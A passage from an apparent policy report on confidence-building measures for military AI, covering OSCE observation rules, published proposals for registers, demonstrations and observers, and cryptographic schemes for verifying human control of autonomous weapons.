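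Software that recognises targets is somewhere in between. An enemy that learned what confuses it could paint or cover its vehicles accordingly, at least until the other side retrained the software. The comparison with cyber exercises is therefore stronger for activities that would reveal how the software fails than for those that mainly show vehicles moving.

Distrust also hasn't always prevented observation, as the 1987 visits between NATO and the Warsaw Pact showed. Soviet policy was changing at the time, so the visits don't prove that Russia and NATO would agree to anything similar today. But they suggest that the cyber research describes what governments will accept when relations are bad, and Miotto uses it that way too.

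### Plans and accidents

Miotto would focus less on software and more on the equipment that carries it. If a state sends a self-navigating drone to gather intelligence along its border, he argues, its neighbours may care less about whether the navigation works than about why the drone is there, which the state can explain without revealing its code.

Chapter II of the Vienna Document already requires states to exchange information on their defence planning, including doctrine, budgets, training programmes and major purchases for the coming years. Miotto proposes that they add their spending on military AI research, the weapons they are equipping with AI, and any doctrine for using it. Chiefs of defence, diplomats and academics could then discuss the information at the OSCE's High-Level Military Doctrine Seminar. A neighbour might learn of a planned AI-equipped brigade years before it appeared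 at an exercise, but would have to take the plan on trust.

Under paragraph 17, in Chapter III, a state whose forces are involved in a hazardous military incident should explain it to the others, and each state names a contact point to do so. Miotto proposes using this procedure for AI failures. If a drone flew into a rival's airspace because its navigation failed, the contact point could explain the fault before the rival treated the flight as a hostile act. He also proposes that states record such incidents in a shared collection, giving the location, the weapon involved and what went wrong.

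The shared collection is hard to reconcile with his view that states will hide the limits of their software, because a report that a program misidentified a target reveals one of those limits. A state has good reason to admit a failure that its neighbour has already seen, since the neighbour could otherwise mistake it for an attack. It has much less reason to report a failure on its own firing range, so the collection would probably contain mostly incidents that other governments already knew about.

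### Demonstrations of new weapons

Paragraph 31, in Chapter IV, requires a state that deploys "a new type of major weapon and equipment system" to arrange a demonstration of it for representatives of all the other participating states. Miotto would apply this requirement to new weapons that use AI.

Miotto's example is an armoured vehicle that navigates by itself. The host could show foreign representatives how the vehicle plans a route and changes it when something blocks the way, and explain what older models could not do. It would not have to hand over the algorithm, the training data or the technical specifications. Miotto thinks a state may want to give such a demonstration, even to its adversaries, because it advertises the state's progress.

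That makes demonstrations easier to agree on than observation, but also less informative. The host chooses the vehicle and will pick a route and obstacles that the vehicle can handle. The visitors see one machine without the brigade that would use it in war, so they learn little about what the army is preparing to do. Miotto accepts that a demonstration would be "limited in scope", but thinks it would give some insight into how the state intends to use AI.

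Paragraph 31 applies only to new types of weapon, but an army can add autonomous navigation to a tank it has owned for 20 years by installing new software and a few sensors. The tank may then be a very different weapon, but the army could reasonably say that it is the same type. To cover such upgrades, states would have to agree on which software changes are large enough to require a demonstration.

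### Egel's proposal for observers

Egel wrote her essay for a competition that the OSCE ran with a Hamburg research institute, and it won second prize. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy published it in January 2021, when Russia still accepted inspections. She was then a doctoral student at Cornell University.

She argues that autonomous weapons are dangerous mainly because other states may misread what the weapons do. The weapons can act faster than people can correct them, and those that keep learning may behave in ways even their users did not expect. Governments also disclose little about which autonomous weapons they have. She cites a 2017 SIPRI study that had to rely on public sources and still found 381 types.

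Egel would have OSCE states take four steps:

- keep a register of the types of autonomous weapon each state owns
- explain which functions are autonomous and how people control them
- exchange their doctrine for using the weapons
- allow site visits and observation, such as watching training or a demonstration of how an operator intervenes.

The observers' main job would be to check whether the information from the other steps was accurate. Suppose a state reports that its armed drones never fire without an operator's approval. Observers could watch a training flight to see whether a drone waits for approval after finding a target, and ask the operator what happens if the radio link fails. It would be harder to determine whether the drone would behave the same way in a war, because the army could change the settings after the observers leave.

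Egel expected states to accept this because the Vienna Document had already made base visits normal. She suggested adding the measures to it or adopting them separately, as the OSCE had done with its cyber measures despite tension between Russia and the United States.

Her examples support the proposals for a register and exchanges better than the proposal for observers. The cyber measures did not include observation. Russia had also rejected changes to the Vienna Document little more than a year earlier, even though they concerned only familiar matters such as troop thresholds and inspections.

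Her proposal also does not specify when a host would have to invite observers. She counts air-defence systems, armed drones and the devices that protect armoured vehicles from incoming missiles as autonomous weapons. Armies train with these all the time, so a duty to admit observers whenever one was in use would be unworkable. A threshold based on troop numbers would not help much either, because a small unit can operate many drones. States could perhaps base the threshold on the number of autonomous weapons in the field, or each open one exercise of their choice a year.

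### Notice of deployments without observers

In the same month, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre described a wide range of measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington. They offered the measures for discussion and did not formally recommend any. They listed "inspections and observers" as a standard kind of confidence-building measure but did not develop it into a proposal for autonomous weapons.

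One proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their warships. States would tell one another about possible deployments of autonomous systems in disputed areas, consult through military channels, and perhaps set up a hotline. They would also agree on how the systems should behave, for example that an uncrewed ship would fire only if fired on first.

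Other states can see what such a ship does, as CNAS points out, though not how it is programmed. They could therefore check compliance from their own ships and aircraft without an invitation. This suits contested seas and borders, where rival forces already meet. It would not help a government learn what a neighbour was practising on a training ground 200 kilometres inland.

CNAS also suggests that militaries mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals to show how much each system does by itself. However, a state could use a false marking. Rules of behaviour have limits too. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued.

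### What governments told UNIDIR

Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* lists ten possible measures for AI in international security, with options for carrying them out. At a closed workshop in late May 2024, UNIDIR, which ran the Menzingen trial, asked government delegates from all the UN's regional groups to score the options. They scored each option from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and from 1 to 4 for expected impact. The table shows a selection.

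| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that might escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles and limits for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish general information on legal reviews of AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
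| Set up a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The list does not include observing exercises, so the scores are only indirect evidence of what delegates would have thought of it. Delegates found it more acceptable to pay for the training of legal reviewers (3.3) than to publish information about their own legal reviews (3.0). Puscas suggests that states may be less inclined to share information about their own procedures. If delegates hesitated to publish general information about their legal reviews, they would probably have hesitated more to allow foreign officers at a test range. But the differences are small, and Puscas warns that the results represent only the states that took part.

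UNIDIR left observation out, although it was aware of the idea. Puscas notes that the UN's collection of military confidence-building measures includes agreements between states to invite one another to demonstrations of new weapons. She also cites a 2013 report by a UN expert group on outer space, whose measures included inviting international observers to launch sites and flight control centres. She warns that measures from other fields may be of limited use as templates for AI, because the technology is complex and has many military uses.

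### Checking the software or its tests

Observers at an exercise see how a system behaves in the weather, terrain and scenario the host has chosen. Testers with access to the software could try many other conditions to find where it fails. This is the main argument for checking the software, but states would resist because a list of failures would be valuable to an enemy.

These proposals differ greatly in how much they would reveal. A state could publish how it tests its systems, publish the results, or let outsiders run their own tests.

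CNAS supports only the first of these. It compares the idea with how the United States handles legal reviews of weapons, encouraging other countries to conduct strict reviews without sharing its own reviews of particular weapons. Even this could have a drawback, because if a rival learned to test its AI better, its weapons would have fewer accidents but would also work better in a war. Governments would have to weigh the risk of accidents against the risk of facing more effective weapons.

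System cards disclose more because they include results. Miotto reports that other researchers have recommended them as a confidence-building measure, but doubts that states will publish them for military systems.

Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, comes closest to outside testing. She proposes an international oversight body that could help arrange third-party audits and set up frameworks for testing AI models, and could assess whether militaries' claims about their systems are sound. Her paper, published by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, takes the EU's AI Act as its model. The act requires developers of high-risk civilian systems to document their research and testing for the authorities, but it does not apply to systems built only for military use.

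A host state might accept observers from an independent body more readily than a rival's officers. The body could report only whether a weapon waits for human approval and keep everything else confidential. But the host would have to trust the body's staff, and it has a reason not to, because the CIA penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

Romansky doesn't expect such a body soon. She thinks one that provides expertise and spreads good practice is more likely in the short term, and doubts that any body could punish a military that ignored its standards. She also says that states can build confidence by exchanging information without verification. She argues that agreement is possible because the EU's diverse members managed it. That precedent is not very reassuring here, since EU members do not expect to fight one another.

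Anand and Nagaich (2026), a retired Indian general and a colonel writing for the United Service Institution of India, propose registers of algorithms to help others understand how AI systems work and what data their developers used to train them. They also want crisis hotlines, shared incident reports and voluntary disclosure of major military AI breakthroughs. They propose joint table-top exercises, in which officials would talk through an imagined crisis, so no foreign officer would need to visit a training ground.

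A full register of military algorithms would reveal far more than a visit to an exercise. But Anand and Nagaich themselves say that expecting hostile states to declare their real capabilities "may just be a utopian and theoretical construct". They have more confidence in measures that clarify how a state would behave, and they consider software much harder to verify than tanks or aircraft.

The next table compares the six works. None of them proposes sending a rival's officers to examine military software.

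| Work | Foreign observers at training or exercises | What states would tell one another | Access to software or its testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egel | Yes, at training with autonomous weapons | Types of weapon, human control, doctrine | None |
| CNAS | Not proposed | Possible deployments in disputed areas | General testing methods |
| Puscas | Not proposed | National strategies, doctrine, legal reviews | Good practice in testing |
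| Miotto | No, but demonstrations of new weapons | Plans, budgets, doctrine, incidents | None |
| Romansky | Not proposed | Policies, practices and risks | Outside audits and model testing, probably later |
| Anand and Nagaich | Not proposed | Policies, breakthroughs, incident reports | Registers of algorithms |

Only Egel proposes having observers at training. None of the works suggests the more modest step of giving advance notice of AI exercises without inviting anyone. CNAS comes closest, but it describes notice of deployments rather than exercises.

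This omission is surprising, because in Europe the threshold for compulsory notice of exercises has always been at or below the threshold for compulsory observation. A state could give notice that an exercise will include 200 autonomous drones, when it will begin and where they will fly, without revealing anything about the software. Neighbours would then be less likely to mistake the drones for an attack.

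### Military AI at the United Nations

Governments discuss military AI in two main UN settings. The General Assembly covers military AI as a whole, including software that only advises commanders. Talks in Geneva concentrate on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. These talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons.

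The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI, at the end of 2024. In the earlier committee vote, 165 states supported the text, while Russia and North Korea opposed it, according to Romansky. Belarus and five others abstained. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the subject. Five regional consultations followed in 2025. Afina attended all of them and describes them in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026). A second resolution, 80/58, led to informal meetings in Geneva in 2026.

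Neither resolution gives a state the right to observe another's AI-enabled exercises or tests. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations and cannot create such a right, and neither could the informal meetings. Russia's vote against the first resolution is also a bad sign for extending observation in Europe, where Russia's exercises cause the most concern.

Romansky counts eight international initiatives on military AI or autonomous weapons and finds that only a minority explicitly include confidence-building measures. Three of them emphasise exchanges of practices. One of the three, the Call to Action from the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (2023), encourages states to share lessons about reducing risks.

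The talks on autonomous weapons have moved further towards rules. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

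The experts have yet to write the text, so they could still include observation in it. Confidence-building measures were on the group's timetable in 2023 and 2024, and states that disagree about a treaty have supported them, though for different reasons. According to Puscas, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, was among those insisting that such measures must not replace binding law. Türkiye wanted to give them priority as part of a step-by-step approach. The United Kingdom said states would need them even if they agreed on a treaty.

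If the eventual rules require human control over attacks, governments will want some evidence that others are complying. Egel suggested in 2021 that information about human control could help states judge compliance with a future ban, and observers at training could provide some of that information. But the rules would cover only autonomous weapons, so a headquarters that used AI to plan an offensive and left the firing to soldiers would probably fall outside them.

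The OSCE would be a more natural place to agree on observers, because its members already have procedures for inviting and escorting them. Its Forum for Security Co-operation and its Parliamentary Assembly discussed military AI between 2019 and 2021, including whether to update the Vienna Document for it. Miotto reports that neither body has held such discussions recently, although discussions have continued in other formats, mainly among like-minded states. A group of those states could start inviting one another to observe AI training without waiting for Russia's consent, though they need reassurance the least.

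## What an observer could learn from watching an AI-enabled force

An army in Europe could exercise with 1,000 uncrewed vehicles and aircraft without having to tell its neighbours. The Vienna Document's notification thresholds depend on numbers of troops, tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery pieces, so an army that replaces soldiers with machines is less likely to reach the troop threshold. If foreign officers did attend, they might not be able to tell which machines were operating autonomously. They could still film the machines' mistakes, which the host would probably want to keep secret.

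### Counting 1,000 machines

Suppose a host plans an exercise for 2,000 troops with 700 aerial drones, 200 two-tonne tracked robots armed with machine guns, 60 armoured robots that carry supplies, and 40 old tanks converted to drive without a crew. That is far fewer than the 9,000 troops that would require notice. The rules for counting the machines are less clear. The Vienna Document's Annex III, which sets out the data states exchange on their weapons, uses the same categories as the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* but doesn't define them. The treaty's definitions are a natural guide, although they belong to a separate agreement.

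Under those definitions, a battle tank is an armoured vehicle of at least 16.5 tonnes, with a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can rotate 360 degrees. The definition doesn't require a crew, so the 40 converted tanks still count. A robotic howitzer would count as artillery if its calibre was 100 millimetres or more.

The smaller robots are harder to classify. The treaty's general definition of an armoured combat vehicle, a self-propelled vehicle with armour and cross-country capability, fits an armoured robot well. But the treaty names only three types. Personnel carriers and infantry fighting vehicles carry a squad of infantry, and heavy armament combat vehicles weigh at least six tonnes and have a gun of at least 75 millimetres. A two-tonne robot with a machine gun is none of these. The host would argue that the list is complete, but a suspicious neighbour could answer that the treaty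 says armoured combat vehicles "include" the three types, which leaves room for others.

| Uncrewed systems | Number | Host's reading | Neighbour's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial drones | 700 | Not counted | Not counted |
| Armed robots | 200 | Not counted | 200 armoured combat vehicles |
| Supply robots | 60 | Not counted | 60 armoured combat vehicles |
| Converted tanks | 40 | 40 tanks | 40 tanks |
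| Thresholds reached | | None | None |

Even on the neighbour's reading, 260 armoured vehicles are well short of the 500 that require notice and observers. If all 1,000 machines were armoured ground robots, the exercise would be at twice the threshold on that reading. But the host would still not have to invite observers unless the force formed a division or at least two brigades or regiments, and 2,000 troops might well form only one brigade.

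The aerial drones don't affect whether the exercise must be opened to observers, because no number of aircraft triggers observation. This holds even though a large armed drone with fixed wings could qualify as a combat aircraft, since the treaty's definition doesn't mention a pilot. If a host's ground forces already require a notification, it must add its air forces when it expects them to fly 200 sorties or more, which 700 drones could do in a morning.

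Better software will widen this gap. If each armed drone needs two people to fly and maintain it, an army needs 2,000 troops to field 1,000 drones. If one operator can supervise 20 drones, the army needs only 50 operators and some mechanics. The host then has fewer people to count, even though the army is no less dangerous.

Small drones can do a great deal of damage to the weapons that a host counts under the Vienna Document. Converted commercial drones costing hundreds or thousands of dollars have hit armoured vehicles, artillery and command posts, according to the NATO Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence's *Addressing the impact of Drones on modern warfare*. *An Austrian Perspective On Training First-Person-View-Drone-Builders And Operators* describes an exercise in which a Ukrainian drone team disrupted an attack by two NATO battalions. The Ukrainians found vehicles parked side by side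 with little or no camouflage and knocked them out one at a time. They also used drones to drop mines on roads, which the battalions then failed to check. A host would count the tanks in such an exercise but not the drones that defeated them. However, the Ukrainians planned their own missions, so the exercise is not evidence of what autonomous drones can do.

In 2017, under Austria's chairmanship, the OSCE cited the use of drones as one reason to modernise the Vienna Document. But a threshold based on the number of drones would be hard to write. Infantry units may use up dozens of small drones in a day's training, so a limit of 500 could cover routine training while missing an exercise with 100 large ones. States could count only armed drones above a certain weight, but that would exclude many of the cheap drones that have done so much damage.

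Observers would need better data. Under the present rules, states supply photographs of their weapon types and, for tanks and heavy armament combat vehicles, the gun's calibre and the vehicle's unladen weight. Annex III has no entry for autonomy, so the data may not distinguish a tank that can drive itself from one that can't. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), the physicist Jürgen Altmann proposes that states exchange similar information about remotely controlled weapons, including their size.

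Until the rules change, a worried neighbour could ask the host to explain the 1,000 machines under the procedure for unusual military activities, which has no threshold. It could also request an inspection of the area, if the host still accepted inspections.

### Who is in control?

A remotely piloted drone sends camera pictures to an operator, who chooses a target and sends back a command to attack. In an autonomous drone, onboard software examines the same kind of pictures and issues the command itself. The airframe, camera and warhead can be identical, and an observer on a hill sees a drone circle, turn and dive in either case.

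The two American officers at Zapad-2025 visited an exercise that included attack drones. They could have noted the number of drones and where they flew, but the flights alone would not have shown them whether a person or a program had chosen the target.

An army can also change the software after the visitors leave. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for a group of experts who want limits on military robots, that making a weapon fully autonomous might be as simple as "throwing a (software) switch". Altmann points out that even if inspectors had examined the program and found no autonomous attack mode, the army could quickly upload a version that had one. A software update may take minutes and leave the vehicle looking exactly as it did before, whereas fitting a larger gun to a tank takes a workshop and leaves a change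 that inspectors can find.

Altmann would have preferred a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, because inspectors and observers at manoeuvres could check for bomb bays, machine guns and missile mounts under the wings. He accepts that it is too late, since about 40 countries already have armed drones.

Observers at an exercise could still look for two signs that Altmann suggests might reveal autonomous weapons in a war. The weapons may react faster than a person could, or there may be more independent groups of drones than the available operators could control. If 30 groups of drones attack different targets at once and the control tent holds six people, software is probably controlling much of the attack. A host could also switch off the radio link to show what a drone does without it.

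None of these clues is conclusive. A drone that carries on without a radio link may only be following a preprogrammed route. A host that wanted to hide its software's role could put 30 soldiers in front of screens, and they might even be real operators who approve every target the software suggests. The US Defense Department's rules on autonomous weapons relied on the idea that a human operator "selects" the target. Gubrud and Altmann objected that the rules didn't make clear what selecting involved, and asked whether an operator with only one group of targets on the screen could just say "Go". An observer can see a soldier press a button, but would find it much harder to judge whether the soldier had the time and information to decide otherwise.

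In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe expected military AI to be among the hardest technologies to control, because military and civilian systems would look alike except in their source code, and so many other systems would depend on AI that governments would refuse to show it. Observers who watch soldiers launch a drone at a plywood tank can tell that its use is military, but they can't tell one military program from another. They would need access to the code for that too, and a host would have the same reasons to refuse.

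Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should concentrate on regulating behaviour when they can't verify capabilities. This is a reason to watch exercises, where observers can see what a force does without inspecting its computers. But Vaynman and Volpe accept that a state that relies on regulating behaviour can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

Gubrud and Altmann are more hopeful about detecting autonomous weapons before they enter service. They expected powerful autonomous weapons to need so much testing under full autonomous control that it would be difficult to conceal. Armies can now do more of that testing in simulation, which weakens the argument, but they would still want to try the weapons in mud, smoke and rain before relying on them.

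For a neighbour that fears an invasion, it may not matter much whether people or AI steer the vehicles, as Miotto argues about drones at a border. Observers could still see whether a force was facing the border and how much ammunition it had brought. They could also look for fuel and spare parts, which a robotic force would still need to invade.

Observers of an AI-enabled force would have fewer people to question. In an exercise with 14,000 troops, they can compare the accounts of many battalion and company commanders. With 2,000 troops and 1,000 machines, they may meet a few officers and a larger number of technicians, none of whom can explain exactly why a neural network chose a particular route. AI that only advises a headquarters is even harder to observe. Observers would see officers reading a screen, as in any modern headquarters, and the host could keep them out of the room.

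### What the cameras could give away

Even if observers can't tell how a machine reaches its decisions, they can record when it fails. Suppose an army's self-driving vehicles get stuck on 5 per cent of field crossings in clear weather and 30 per cent in fog. Foreign observers watch 20 of them cross a foggy field. If the failures are independent, there is about an 89 per cent chance that at least four will get stuck. If fog had no effect, the chance would be less than 2 per cent. Watching this one exercise would therefore usually be enough for the observers to suspect that the vehicles perform worse in fog.

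The weakness would also be more useful to the observers than a similar one among human drivers. Watching six soldiers get lost in fog would teach them only about those six, but if the robots all run the same program, every vehicle of that type in the army probably has the same problem. The host could fix them all with one update, but only if it noticed the fault and knew how to correct it.

Recordings could expose tactics as well. A group of attack drones might always approach from the same side, or always send a second drone 40 seconds after the first. Human crews have habits too, but these vary more between crews. If the drones' software follows fixed rules, an enemy may be able to predict their next attack from a few recordings and time its defence accordingly.

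Some countermeasures could be cheap. Jane Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes experiments in which stickers on a street sign made image-recognition software mistake it for a different sign. At a 2019 conference, the researcher Hava Siegelmann suggested that an adversary might make a tank look like a delivery truck to such software. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but an enemy with film of one weapon's mistakes needs only a trick that works on that weapon.

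A War on the Rocks article applies Coe and Vaynman's theory to AI verification. It also notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equal and vulnerable. If states think the winner of an AI race could gain a lasting monopoly, they have less reason to hold back or to show their rivals anything.

Armies don't always guard their weaknesses so carefully, though. The public account of the Ukrainian drone team's success names the battalions' poor camouflage and inadequate defences against drones. Publishing such failures helps other allied units avoid them. The Ukrainians were friends helping with training, and NATO would presumably have been less willing to let Russian officers watch. But an army that is willing to publish a weakness loses little by letting observers see it.

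### AI as an observer's tool

If the host allows cameras, two observers who each film for six hours a day over five days bring home 60 hours of video. Analysts might once have studied a few important scenes, but with AI they can search all of it. Software can log each vehicle, read its markings, and measure the time between an order and the first movement. It can then compare the results with satellite pictures and film from earlier exercises.

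Vaynman foresaw that this would make hosts more nervous. Hosts used to have a fairly good idea of what to hide from visitors. Once the visitors' government can use AI to combine many sources, a detail that seems harmless may turn out to be valuable, and hosts can't know in advance which one. When Vaynman wrote in 2021, most image software recognised only the kinds of objects it had been trained on. Today's models can search long videos, transcribe conversations and answer questions about what they contain, so hosts have more reason to worry now.

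The earlier signalling example shows how this could stop visits altogether. An innocent host that closed its rooms and covered its equipment came out only 1 unit ahead by inviting observers. It would start refusing visits if the prospect of AI analysis raised its expected loss of secrets from 2 units to more than 3, even if the analysis would actually fail.

Vaynman explains why observers would find it hard to reassure the host. A visiting state needs what she calls "demonstrable control", the ability to show the host exactly what it is collecting. A host can examine a camera and keep a copy of the pictures, as the Open Skies Treaty provided, but it can't examine the computers abroad that will analyse them. The visitors could describe their software to prove its limits, but this would reveal their own AI capabilities. Even a neural network's developers may be unable to explain fully what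 it extracts from a picture.

Vaynman raises the same objection to using drones as observers. They could be useful at an exercise when inspectors are hard to send, but a drone could leave its agreed route and collect other information more easily than an aircraft carrying officers from both sides.

AI could also help observers with their proper job. It could recognise the same vehicles at two training grounds, which would help to show that a host had split one exercise into two. A country with a handful of analysts would benefit more from this than the United States. The host could also film a rehearsal from where the observers will stand and use AI to check what the film reveals. If it reveals little, the host might let the observers come closer.

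AI may make human observers more useful as a check on what satellites seem to show, though some governments may conclude that with AI and satellites they no longer need to visit. Vaynman expects this combination to make agreements without inspectors easier, because a state can watch its rival from outside without asking the rival to reveal anything more. But she also warns that states can fool image-recognition software with decoys and use AI to make false satellite pictures. Analysts may eventually discover the deception, but she notes that for an exercise, a delay of a few days may matter. An officer who can inspect a tank up close is harder to deceive.

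### Sealing the records

Since observers can't see whether a person or a program chose a target, Gubrud and Altmann proposed that armies record each attack and let an outside body check selected records later. They designed the scheme for a future treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. It was meant for checking attacks in war, but it could also work at an exercise.

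The scheme depends on a cryptographic hash function, a calculation that turns a computer file of any length into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing even one bit gives a different code. Nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the code or find another file that matches it.

A state can use this to commit itself to a record without showing it. Let $m$ be the record and $r$ a long random number that the state keeps secret. It calculates

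$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means that the state joins the two together. It gives $c$ to the other side and keeps $r$ and $m$. If it later has to show the record, it hands over $r$ and $m$, and the other side repeats the calculation. A matching result shows that the state hasn't changed the record since it gave out the code.

The random number matters when a record is short. Without it, if $m$ could only be "human" or "machine", the other side could calculate the code for each word and see which one matched. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme doesn't add a random number, but its records contain video, which nobody could guess.

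In their scheme, an attack would go as follows:

1. The control station records the pictures shown to the operator, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It also records codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A "glass box" at the station stores a hash of this record with the time of the command. Both sides know the design of the box and its software, which is why it is glass and not black.
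3. The station sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon. That box also stores the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes and check that the boxes work. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. If the organisation later has doubts about an attack, it asks for the record and checks it against the hash.

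The command must come before the shot. The matching entry on the weapon also shows that the weapon was in contact with the control station around that time. Someone who stole all of the organisation's hashes would learn nothing useful about the weapons.

Altmann's 2024 version adds that the organisation would wait until a record no longer mattered to the fighting, perhaps for months but probably not much more than a year. It could choose attacks at random as well as those that looked suspicious. A drone that destroys itself in an attack would first send its data to the control station.

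Observers could take the hashes home from an exercise and ask for a sample of the records later. Suppose the force carries out 400 mock attacks and software chooses the target in 20 of them, although the host has said that people choose every target. If the observers open 10 records at random, they have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. With 50 records, the chance rises to about 94 per cent. The host would have to reveal what its operators saw in those 50 attacks, and therefore how good the weapons' cameras were, but it could keep the other 350 records closed.

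These figures assume the records are genuine and complete. A hash can show that nobody altered a video after it was sealed, but not that the video was genuine. A host could film an operator pressing buttons while software made the decisions, or use weapons without glass boxes and leave those attacks out of the records. Observers could help with both problems by counting the attacks and watching some operators at work. Altmann says researchers still need to study how states might cheat.

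He also suggests that states could start before agreeing on a ban, as a confidence-building measure, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. For a treaty, he would like states to accept observers at manoeuvres too, preferably treaty organisation staff rather than officers from rival states.

### Checking software without reading it

A state could use the same method to seal the software itself. During an exercise, the host would give observers a hash of the program in its drones. A year later, inspectors at an airbase could have a drone recalculate the hash. If the two hashes matched, the program would be the same one the observers had seen, and the host would not have revealed any of its code.

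Comparing a hash of the software with one recorded during a visit could reveal later changes, but the method has several weaknesses. The host could program a drone to store the old code and display it while running a new program, so both sides would need to trust the device that read the software. Armies also update their software often, and a changed hash would not distinguish a trivial correction from a new attack mode. If the original program contained an autonomous mode that was switched off during the exercise, the host could switch it on later without changing the program. Gubrud and Altmann considered it virtually impossible to prove that software has no such option, so they chose to check records of attacks instead.

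Zero-knowledge proofs could go further. Vaynman explains that researchers working on nuclear warheads have explored using them to show that two objects match without revealing the details of either. For software, the host would first seal its program with a hash, and both sides would agree on test situations. The host would then run the program on them and produce a mathematical proof that the sealed program gave the stated answers. The other side could check the proof without seeing the program.

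Cryptographers have made such proofs for neural networks, although producing one takes far more computing power than running the network normally. A list of the pictures that a target-recognition program got wrong would help an enemy, so the host might agree to prove only that the program never ordered an attack without an approval signal. The proof would cover only the agreed tests, and inspectors would still have to make sure that the weapons ran the program that had passed them.

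States would also have to agree on who keeps the sealed codes (hashes). SIPRI (2026) examines distributed ledgers, in which several parties hold copies of the same records so that none can change them unnoticed, as a way to protect reports on biological weapons controls. OSCE states could store hashes from exercises this way and would then not need a single trusted intermediary. But neither a ledger nor a hash shows whether a record was true when it was made.

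The individual parts of these schemes are more advanced than the schemes themselves.

| Part of the scheme | Already in use or under research | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Hash codes | In widespread civilian use | Sealing records of attacks for an outside body |
| Recordings of remotely controlled attacks | Routine in armed forces, according to Altmann | Letting outsiders check a sample |
| Glass boxes | Design outlined in 2013; Altmann was still calling for development and testing in 2024 | Fitting them to weapons and control stations |
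| Zero-knowledge proofs | Research on warheads and neural networks | Proving how a weapon's software behaves |
| Distributed ledgers | In civilian use; SIPRI examines them for biological weapons controls | Holding hashes from military exercises |

Opinions differ on how much verification states need. Altmann notes that the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended looking for technical solutions. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, calls military AI "comparatively invisible". It studied 128 arms-control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight, which it treats as a warning to optimists. Gubrud and Altmann draw a more hopeful lesson from similar cases, such as the bans on expanding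 bullets and blinding lasers, which states regularly respect without verification. However, those weapons offer a much smaller military advantage than autonomous ones might, so states have less reason to cheat.

Altmann thinks engineers should first test the glass boxes and hash codes in simulations. Trials with real weapons would need governments to co-operate, and he suggests modelling them on joint projects such as Britain and Norway's study of how to verify nuclear disarmament. He expects the equipment to cost very little compared with the weapons. Two friendly armies could begin with a single drone and control station at an exercise, where one side would try to forge the records and the other would try to detect the forgery.
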